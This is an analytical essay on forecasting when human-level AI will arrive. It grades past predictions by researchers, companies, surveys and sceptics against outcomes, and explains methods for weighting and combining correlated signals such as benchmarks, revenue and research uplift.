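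Tadepalli's other objection applies even if the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027. People with long timelines usually expect AI to need data from outside AI research before it can match experts in medicine, law or management. METR's assessment doesn't cover how quickly an automated researcher could get that data or do without it, so it is much better evidence for the Superhuman AI Researcher than for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

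### Forecasting from evidence that others can't see

Outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR. It controlled its own conclusions, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed their work. It also publicly criticised the redactions, although it might lose access in future for doing so. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

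However, Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to go public that month, so it had a commercial interest in how its progress looked. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration also supports that appeal.

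A forecaster can put a number on her trust. Suppose she would give the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if AI were really speeding up Anthropic's progress by about 1.7x, and a 10% chance if most of the acceleration had other causes. If she thinks METR is 70% likely to be right about the cause, her forecast is:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

The redacted evidence could raise her forecast to nearly 60% or lower it towards 10%, a much larger change than another benchmark score is likely to cause. A similar assessment of OpenAI would help almost as much. OpenAI adopted reasoning models in 2024, so any new acceleration there in 2026 would presumably have another cause, such as AI helping with the research.

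## Checking each camp's near-term expectations against what happened

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic, but they can check how well the people interpreting it have forecast in the past. Although few predictions of human-level AI have come due, most forecasters have also predicted what AI would do or how much revenue it would generate in the meantime, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed.

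In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machine intelligence would produce significant industrial spin-off and, separately, when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Almost nobody expected human-level computers within ten years, and most chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50. Nobody could show that the 20-year forecast was wrong until 1992, or test the 50-year forecast until 2022, but anyone could have checked a prediction about industrial use much sooner.

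### How to score a forecast

The best predictions to check are about something measurable, and the forecaster wrote them down beforehand. If a prediction gives a level and a date, the error is easiest to express as a ratio of times:

pace ratio = time the forecaster expected it to take / time it took

Suppose a forecaster said in January 2024 that AI would reach some test score in four years, and it took two. Her pace ratio is 2, meaning that AI moved twice as fast as she expected. A ratio below 1 means that AI moved more slowly than she expected. The ratio puts predictions about revenue and mathematics on the same scale, and it suits quantities that grow exponentially. For example, if revenue is growing fivefold a year, a forecast of half the actual figure is only about five months behind.

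For predictions that give a probability, the likelihood ratio does the same job. It compares the probabilities that two forecasters gave to whatever happened.

Some correct predictions deserve little credit. The prediction that AI will not transform the economy next year has been right every year so far, but making it requires no theory of AI. A forecaster shows skill by beating a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's trend will continue.

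People can also be right about what drives progress but wrong about the date. In the 2023 dialogue that Habryka hosted, Cotra praised the roboticist Hans Moravec for tying AI's progress to computing power. Erdil replied that in 1988 Moravec had apparently expected AI to match the human brain by about 2010. If AI did so in 2037, roughly Cotra's median at the time, it would have taken 49 years instead of the 22 Moravec expected, a pace ratio of 0.45.

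### The 2023 dialogue three years later

Erdil's own median scenario was steady progress, with an AI industry that resembled today's technology industry and did not transform the economy. Two of his predictions are specific enough to score.

| Erdil's prediction, November 2023 | Expected | Happened | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad | In about 5 years | July 2025, after 20 months | 3 |
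| A single AI company earns about $30 billion a year | In about 10 years | By September 2026, after 34 months | 3.5 |

Anthropic alone took in more than $30 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Both of Erdil's predictions were therefore too slow by a factor of three or more, even though one was about a test and the other about money.

In a 2025 comment, Erdil cut his median wait for the automation of remote jobs from 40 years to 30. It was already clear that advances in mathematics and revenue would come early, and both had moved two or three times faster than he expected. He did not shorten the wait by the same factor because he thought AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks and act independently was still roughly on trend. Dividing 40 years by three would have given a date of about 2037. His current median, even for full automation, is 2040, so he has since made most of that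 correction.

Cotra was too optimistic about how soon AI would produce economic value and too pessimistic about its progress on benchmarks. She said in 2023 that she had been consistently wrong since 2020 about how readily impressive laboratory results would turn into economic value, and that products had only just reached the level she had pictured in 2021. In late 2023 and early 2024, she helped fund benchmarks that test AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected AI to saturate them in two to three years, as it had with the previous generation of tests. A year later, they seemed likely to last only 1 to 1.5 years, about half as long as she had expected.

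Other commenters questioned whether progress had been that fast. On Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, the models available in late 2024 failed nearly every task that took people more than 40 minutes. Defenders replied that those times came from the fastest teams in the world, so an ordinary professional would need much longer. The best AI score on Cybench then rose from 35% to 82% during 2025, which supports Cotra's reading.

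Kokotajlo also admitted an error. He had assumed at least one company would wholeheartedly pursue the fastest route to AGI, and had underestimated the tedious work needed to make AI useful. He thought this pushed his forecast back by a few years.

Erdil and Cotra favoured a larger correction. They cited Hofstadter's law, which holds that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. To allow for it, Erdil would multiply his estimates, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Doubling a three-year forecast and adding three years to it both give six years, but a 20-year forecast becomes 40 years if doubled and 23 if three years are added.

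Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend. Nobody halves the slope of a chip performance trend just because projects usually run late. The record since then mostly supports him. The assistant Cotra imagined, which would book flights and buy groceries, came late. Forecasts that assumed the measured trends in time horizons and revenue would slow down did badly.

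### Cotra's predictions for 2026

Cotra made another forecast in January 2026, when the best 50% time horizon was about five hours. Her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she decided her forecast was much too low.

She traced the error to the trend she had chosen in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If a five-hour horizon doubles every d months, a year later it is:

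5 × 2^(12/d) hours

METR's original doubling time of seven months gives about 16 hours. The trend since 2024 gives 43 hours, and the trend during 2025 alone gives 54. Cotra had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, then raised the answer slightly. She concluded that she should have extended the trend from the previous year instead of the previous seven years.

She revised her forecast to a horizon of more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. In September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours. That is at the top of her original range, but her upward revision may prove too large.

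She also named ten tasks, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August, she scored them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models.

| Area | Task she thought 80% likely | August 2026 | Task she thought 20% likely | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
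| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a text game as good as an admired example | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

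If Cotra's predictions were perfectly calibrated, AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. With more than four months left, it had probably completed three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead and logistics only on track. She noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to suit AI.

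The wedding is the most useful failure for forecasting ordinary work because customers would pay for an AI wedding planner and no regulator forbids one. Cotra thought AI was still too unreliable, and its judgement too poor, for a real project of that size.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, is the most detailed set of predictions from people who expect human-level AI soon. In its scenario, AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. The group considered this one likely path, and their median dates were later.

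In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a pace ratio for each measurable prediction. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the AI 2027 scenario was published in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months, until October, which gives a pace ratio of about a third.

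They then averaged the ratios within each category of prediction, and averaged the categories. AI was moving at 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the kind of average, which they summarised as 65%. The ratios for the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than what AI could do.

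That choice affects the forecast. The scenario's rapid acceleration begins around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, and at 84%, after 25 months, in May 2027. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved their estimate of the start to mid-2028.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
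|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Revenue is furthest ahead of the scenario. At the scenario's assumed growth rate for 2026, its leading company would reach $65 billion in spring 2027, about six months after Anthropic did.

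The ratio for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. Horizons lengthened 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model in which AI became a superhuman programmer in March 2027. But their original graph contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and measured against that curve the ratio was only 0.66. Their estimate of how much AI sped up research was also behind the prediction, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

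Many of the scenario's descriptions were accurate, including that personal assistants would struggle to attract users in mid-2025 while coding agents began to change programming. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead, but the real lead was probably two months at most. It was less accurate about mid-2026, when it had China merging its AI projects and making computing power a national priority, which apparently had not happened.

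Lifland and colleagues reported that the overall ratio had risen to 70–90% by August 2026. A ratio of 75% would put the arrival of the Automated Coder in mid-2027, while 60% would put it in early 2028. The largest forecasting error was about how prominent AI would become among the public's concerns. Kokotajlo gave the exercise only a little weight, moving his forecast one month earlier.

Three months later, METR's work at Anthropic implied that AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7x, which Lifland and colleagues calculated was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, AI's contribution to research had been far behind the other measures. The rest of the scenario depends on that contribution, so the average of 70 to 90% had hidden the most important uncertainty.

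The authors' view of their own record also changed. Their 2025 model had forecast a superhuman programmer in December 2028, and Lifland had moved his own median back to 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August he was glad he had done so, because 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected AI to surpass the best researchers in 2027, which is a harder milestone than a superhuman programmer and earlier than both previous dates.

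### Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic officially told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, a more specific prediction than AI companies often make. Anthropic used the term for systems that are at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work independently for days or weeks.

Ryan Greenblatt made Anthropic's prediction testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research, all the remote work of most scientific laboratories, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be wrong. Writing in autumn 2025, he gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

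He also worked backwards to estimate what would have to happen first if AI progressed smoothly. Anthropic had not published such checkpoints, so these are his reconstruction of its view.

| Date | Speed-up for research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5x | Many months |
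| December 2026 | Virtually all engineering automated | All |

Estimates of the speed-up vary too much to show whether this timeline is on track, but the length of tasks that AI can complete is far behind it. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed just under half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On this timeline, they should already have been completing most tasks that take months. Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI, but probably not by that much.

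Greenblatt expected slower progress than occurred. The trend he relied on implied that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview reached both levels in April. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he sharply raised his forecast for software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. He expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on such tasks even if they would take a person years, but would reach 90% reliability only on those that would take hours or days.

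If powerful AI doesn't arrive by July 2027, Greenblatt will deserve only a little more credit than Anthropic. He gave it a 6% chance of arriving by then, and interpreted Anthropic's statement as a probability of about 50%. On those figures, its not arriving would favour Greenblatt by a likelihood ratio of 1.9 (94 to 50), while its arriving would favour Anthropic by about 8 (50 to 6).

Company leaders have done badly on some shorter-term predictions. Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt judged that this had not happened, but he also considered the share of code written by AI a poor measure. Anthropic's staff were reporting speed-ups of only 20 to 40% while AI wrote a large share of their code. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September. It marked one as correct, about the mathematics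 olympiad, and four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year.

Five predictions are too few to judge anybody, and the site deliberately collects the loudest ones, which are often the most extreme. Todd reviewed a wider range of forecasts in October 2026 and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

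### What surveys and panels expected

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing forecasters after learning who was right. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI scored the results. Most respondents were fairly new to AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
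|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

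The respondents did well on most benchmarks but underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of that error came from the survey's out-of-date figure for the companies' combined revenue, which was $4.7 billion when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was for 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting point. The remaining gap, between $22 billion and the actual $30.4 billion, arose because respondents expected slower growth.

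Survey respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate overall than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence about the wider dispute, because 90% of respondents expected such machines by 2040. Hardly anyone shared the view Erdil held at the time, that remote jobs would take decades to automate.

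The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, includes many more people with long timelines. Todd, a panel member, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level he had not expected until about 2030. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, his forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, also well above average, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

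Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. About half a year after they did so, the panel gave much lower forecasts for a later date. People immersed in the short-timelines debate predicted this benchmark much better than the panel did.

The panel repeated the mistake with time horizons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by December. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours and the public said 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original figure and almost twice the recent doubling time. Cotra had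 made nearly the same mistake in January.

Experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would have an 80% time horizon of eight hours, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people eight hours. Superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after April, it would have reached eight hours in autumn 2026.

Panel members did somewhat better on deployment but were still too cautious. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July. Most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Todd overestimated revenue. His median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion, about twice what the two companies were earning in the autumn. He was right that there would be no large effects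 on growth or employment by now.

### Sceptics' predictions and self-driving cars

Sceptics' predictions for specific dates have been most accurate when they were about ordinary use. In January 2025, Gary Marcus predicted that during that year companies would hype AI agents, which would stay unreliable outside narrow uses, that AI would replace fewer than one worker in ten, and that developers would make little or no profit from their models. All of these predictions were broadly right.

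These successes do little to support Marcus's longer timelines, because *AI 2027* described 2025 in much the same way, with agents that were "impressive in theory" and unreliable in practice. The likelihood ratio between the two camps is therefore close to 1. Marcus did differ from people with short timelines in dismissing rapid progress in mathematics, and he was wrong.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept one of the longest public records of forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of milestones with the earliest year he thought each could happen, and he has reviewed it every January since. He predicted driverless taxis with fixed stops in a large American city no earlier than 2021, ones that could collect and drop off passengers anywhere within a limited area no earlier than 2032, and a robot as attentive and faithful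 as a dog no earlier than 2048.

At first, Brooks looked much wiser than the car companies, several of which had promised self-driving cars by about 2020. Paul Christiano shared the companies' optimism and lost bets he made in 2016, at even odds, that driverless taxis would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. Cotra cited those bets in the 2023 dialogue as a reason to distrust forecasts based on seeing how something could be done.

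But Brooks was too pessimistic about the later stages. In June 2024, eight years before his earliest date, the driverless-taxi company Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone, and passengers could travel between places of their choice across the city. Self-driving cars therefore came later than enthusiasts expected but sooner than Brooks, a prominent sceptic, predicted.

Self-driving cars took so long partly because they had to be extremely reliable before they could run without a driver. In the United States, there is a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles looks finished in a demonstration, but its failures would have to become tens of thousands of times rarer to be as rare as fatal accidents. Cotra recalled that computer vision had seemed good enough for cars, except in rare or hostile conditions, for five to ten years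 before driverless services became viable.

This precedent applies well to surgery, reasonably well to an assistant that spends its owner's money, and much less well to AI research, where a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. A company can run an unreliable agent a hundred times and keep the best result, which is impossible with a taxi journey.

### Which signals forecasters misjudged

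| Signal | Usual error | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Far too slow | Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in 2025 |
| Benchmarks and time horizons | Too slow, often by a factor of two or more | Forecasts for SWE-bench were too high |
| AI companies' revenue since 2024 | Too low, often by about half | Todd's forecast for 2026 was too high |
| Consumer assistants and self-driving cars | Too soon | Brooks expected flexible robotaxis too late |
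| Public concern about AI | Too high | |
| Growth and employment | Roughly right in expecting little change | |

Some of these patterns are recent. An analyst at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, studied an earlier forecasting tournament and found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but somewhat overestimated economic indicators. Cotra made the same two errors in those years. Revenue forecasts became too low only after there were coding agents that companies would pay a lot for. AI researchers haven't always been too cautious either. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and concluded that their overall expectations had been "just right". The survey that put a famous mathematical proof around 2054 came eight years after the 2016 survey.

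Todd identified two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. He also misjudged low scores. On a benchmark where the odds of success grow at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point gain and expects the next to be about as small will therefore underestimate how quickly scores climb.

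A single bad input can also ruin a careful model. In 2020, Cotra estimated when there would be enough computing power for transformative AI. She predicted spending on data centres and the price of computing quite accurately. But she assumed that better methods would make AI's use of computing power 30% more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation that her efficiency estimate came mainly from a study of an easy image-recognition task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

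Forecasts about consumer products were wrong for a different reason. An assistant has to read messages, use unfamiliar websites, remember preferences and avoid expensive mistakes, and it is useless if it does any one of these badly. If a booking takes ten steps and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time, only about 35% of bookings succeed. At 99% per step, about 90% succeed. An assistant can therefore look hopeless until shortly before it works, and people who judge it by what it does best will expect it too soon.

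### Why a good record may not settle the date

A forecast of human-level AI depends on how fast the forecaster expects some signal to rise and how high they think it must go. Near-term predictions test only the first. Two people could have predicted GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon perfectly, while one thinks a horizon of one work-year is enough to automate most remote jobs and the other thinks those jobs need abilities that METR's tasks don't measure. They would have the same track record even though their forecasts for human-level AI were decades apart. Epoch AI made this point about Lifland and Erdil, who disagreed more about what benchmarks mean than about how quickly scores would rise.

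A long list of successes may also contain little independent evidence. Suppose a bullish forecaster considered each of five results twice as likely as a cautious one did: FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons, Cybench and revenue. If the results were independent, the likelihood ratio in her favour would be 2⁵, or 32. If all five happened because the faster trend of 2024 continued, she was right about one thing, and the ratio could be as low as 2.

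People also disagree about how much errors in near-term forecasts should change long-term ones. Experts on the LEAP panel rated AI's expected impact by 2040 at 7.86 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and 8.06 the following spring, although AI had beaten most of their near-term forecasts in between. Their median date for AGI was 2050. They could defend such a small change if they had always expected reliability or adoption to be the obstacle, but not if their timelines were long because they expected slow progress on benchmarks.

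A fairer test is therefore to check each forecaster against the measure they named as decisive. For Erdil in 2025, this was whether AI could stay coherent and act independently over long tasks. Time horizons and Remote Labor Index scores have grown rapidly since then, which counts against his old forecast and is consistent with his decision to bring it forward. Narayanan and Kapoor named adoption, which has been fast among programmers but has yet to change growth or employment much across the economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland named how much AI speeds up AI research. This speedup was behind their scenario until the autumn of 2026, and is now ahead of it if METR is right about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

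## Combining the signals into one forecast

Erdil, Kokotajlo, and Narayanan and Kapoor each treat a different measure as decisive. A forecaster who thinks any of them could be right has to turn several estimates into one probability. The simplest way is a weighted mixture:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities that three methods give for the same event by the same date. The weights add up to 1, and each weight is the forecaster's probability that its method is the right one to trust.

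As an illustration, suppose measurements of research speed imply a 60% chance, benchmark trends 40% and revenue 35%. If the forecaster gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, her forecast is:

0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 35% = 49%

Multiplying likelihood ratios suits separate pieces of evidence, and it can push a forecast beyond what any single signal would justify. When rival methods use much the same evidence to estimate a date, it is more suitable to take a mixture of their forecasts, which always falls between the lowest and highest of them.

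Mixing probabilities also differs from averaging dates. If one method points to about 2028 and another to about 2048, mixing keeps both possibilities, while averaging gives 2038, which isn't likely under either method.

### Making forecasts comparable

The formula works only if every probability refers to the same event under the same conditions, and in published forecasts they often don't. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and gave an 80% chance that it would. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s.

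The panel is also forecasting a demanding event. The AI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half the panel then has to agree that such a system exists. An Automated Coder could therefore arrive many years earlier without contradicting the panel's forecast.

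Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on a different assumption, that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose someone accepts a 40% chance by the end of 2027 on that assumption, but sees a one-in-four chance that companies or governments will slow development enough to rule it out. Her actual forecast should be three-quarters of 40%, or 30%.

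### The same evidence under different weights

The figures in this table are invented. The event is AI becoming able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The first three rows give the probabilities that each kind of evidence implies alone. The last three rows are weighted averages of those probabilities, with the weights listed in the same order as the first three rows.

| Method | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | Median |
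|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed | 40% | 65% | 80% | 87% | Late 2029 |
| Benchmarks | 15% | 40% | 70% | 82% | Mid-2032 |
| Economic use | 3% | 10% | 30% | 50% | End of 2040 |
| Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 31% | 55% | 73% | 82% | Mid-2030 |
| Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 18% | 39% | 64% | 77% | Early 2033 |
| Weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 9% | 22% | 43% | 60% | Early 2038 |

The 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 weights resemble the AI Futures Project's priorities, and the 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 weights resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's. Two forecasters, each using one of these sets, could agree on every number in the first three rows and still have medians more than seven years apart.

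A small weight can matter a lot for early dates. The forecaster who relies mainly on economic use gives research speed a weight of 0.1, but it accounts for 4 of the 9 percentage points in her 2028 forecast. Forecasters who disagree about the next two years therefore disagree mostly about whether the fastest method deserves a weight of 0.1 or 0.7.

The weights should also depend on the event being forecast. Revenue, for example, should get much more weight in a forecast of economic growth than in a forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

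### How the AI Futures Model uses three trends

The AI Futures Model is a computer simulation of AI development that is run many times with different assumptions. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. The simulation projects the growth of effective compute from the supply of chips, the number of researchers and the help that AI gives them.

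To get a date for the Automated Coder, the authors also need to know how much effective compute it requires, which nobody can measure yet. In the August 2026 version, they estimate this in three separate ways:

- **Time horizon.** The forecaster guesses how long an Automated Coder's time horizon would be and how quickly horizons lengthen as effective compute grows.
- **Revenue.** The forecaster guesses the leading AI company's annualised revenue when an Automated Coder first exists, and extends the past relationship between revenue and capability to that level.
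- **Coding uplift.** The forecaster estimates current uplift and how fast it is growing. The model combines these with an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty, and works out when AI could do all of them.

The authors run the model with each method and combine the results, each using their own weights. All of them give the most weight to uplift, the gain from AI, partly because its threshold is the clearest. The other reason, according to AI Futures Project, is that uplift grows closer to exponentially with effective compute than time horizons do, so the forecast date depends less on a guess about how the growth rate will change.

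That guess matters a lot for time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's alternative has 8. A simpler model leaves out more of the process, but it is easier to understand and less likely to fit noise in the data.

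Time horizons do have advantages. They are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

A reader of the August post objected that even a very large speed-up for programmers doesn't show that AI could work without them. A speed-up does limit how much work people can still do, since at 20x they can spend at most 5% of the time the work used to take. But that 5% might include decisions that are essential to the company, so evidence that AI can complete whole projects alone should count separately.

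### Allowing for unknown errors

Each author then adjusted the model's forecast. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier and became slightly more confident. Lifland moved his later, because the model might contain mistakes he had not noticed and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. Halstead thought the model's probabilities were too high, so he cut the chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

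Lifland and colleagues published the resulting forecasts for the Automated Coder in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters almost agreed about how soon human-level AI could arrive, but the dates by which they gave it a 90% chance of arriving were 40 years apart. Much of that gap comes from their different estimates of the chance that the model was missing something important.

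A forecaster can make this adjustment explicit by adding "the model is wrong" to the mixture. Halstead would get roughly the same cuts by giving the model a weight of 0.8 and giving a weight of 0.2 to a vague alternative with a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. This would show others how much he distrusts the model and what he would believe without it.

### What agreement between the methods is worth

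Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". But one person's three guesses can easily agree because that person already has a date in mind. The AI Futures Project admits that this may have biased its forecasters, and Lifland had seen the output of a simplified uplift model before he chose his uplift figures.

The methods also share the model's projection of how fast AI improves. Suppose they put the Automated Coder 20, 23 and 26 points above today's best ECI score. If scores keep rising at the current rate of 15 points a year, the three dates are 16, 18 and 21 months away. If progress slows to 10 points a year, they are 24, 28 and 31 months away, so the original dates would be 8 to 10 months too early even though the methods still agree fairly well. Agreement therefore suggests that no single method has gone badly wrong,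 but the methods could still all share an error.

A fourth method compares real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo saw further convergence in it, but the comparison includes revenue and uplift, so it partly repeats the other methods.

If n methods have errors of similar size, and any two of those errors have correlation ρ, together they are worth this many independent methods:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

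When the errors of three methods have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the methods together provide only as much information as 1.15 independent ones. If each typically misses by 18 months, their average would miss by about 17 months, compared with about 10 if they were independent. Forecasters have to guess the correlation, because the first Automated Coder will arrive only once and they can't estimate it from a single outcome.

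### Signals with a common cause

Benchmark scores, revenue and uplift all rise when models become more capable, so a forecaster who gives each full weight counts the same improvement three times.

For example, the three measures that Epoch AI found to have accelerated were ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. All three seem to have sped up because of reasoning models. Together they make it more certain that the speed-up was real, but because they seem to share a cause, they are not three independent reasons to expect another speed-up.

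Causation also runs in the other direction. As Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, higher revenue pays for more computing power, which helps companies build better models. Higher uplift also speeds up the research that improves the models.

Todd also shows how a total can grow at an increasing rate when none of its parts does. The leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total.

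To avoid double counting, a forecaster can ask how surprising each new signal is given the ones she already knows. Suppose she starts at 25% and sees a jump in benchmark scores with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises her forecast to 40%. Revenue then jumps too, which by itself would also have a ratio of 2. But better models usually sell better, so given the benchmark result, she puts the probability of the revenue jump at 80% if human-level AI is near and 70% if it is far, a ratio of only 1.14. Uplift also rises, and given the first two signals, she puts the probability of that at 60% if human-level AI is near and 45% if it is far, a ratio of 1.33. Together, the three ratios multiply her odds by about 3 and bring her forecast to 50%. If she had counted each signal at its full ratio of 2, she would have multiplied her odds by 8 and reached 73%.

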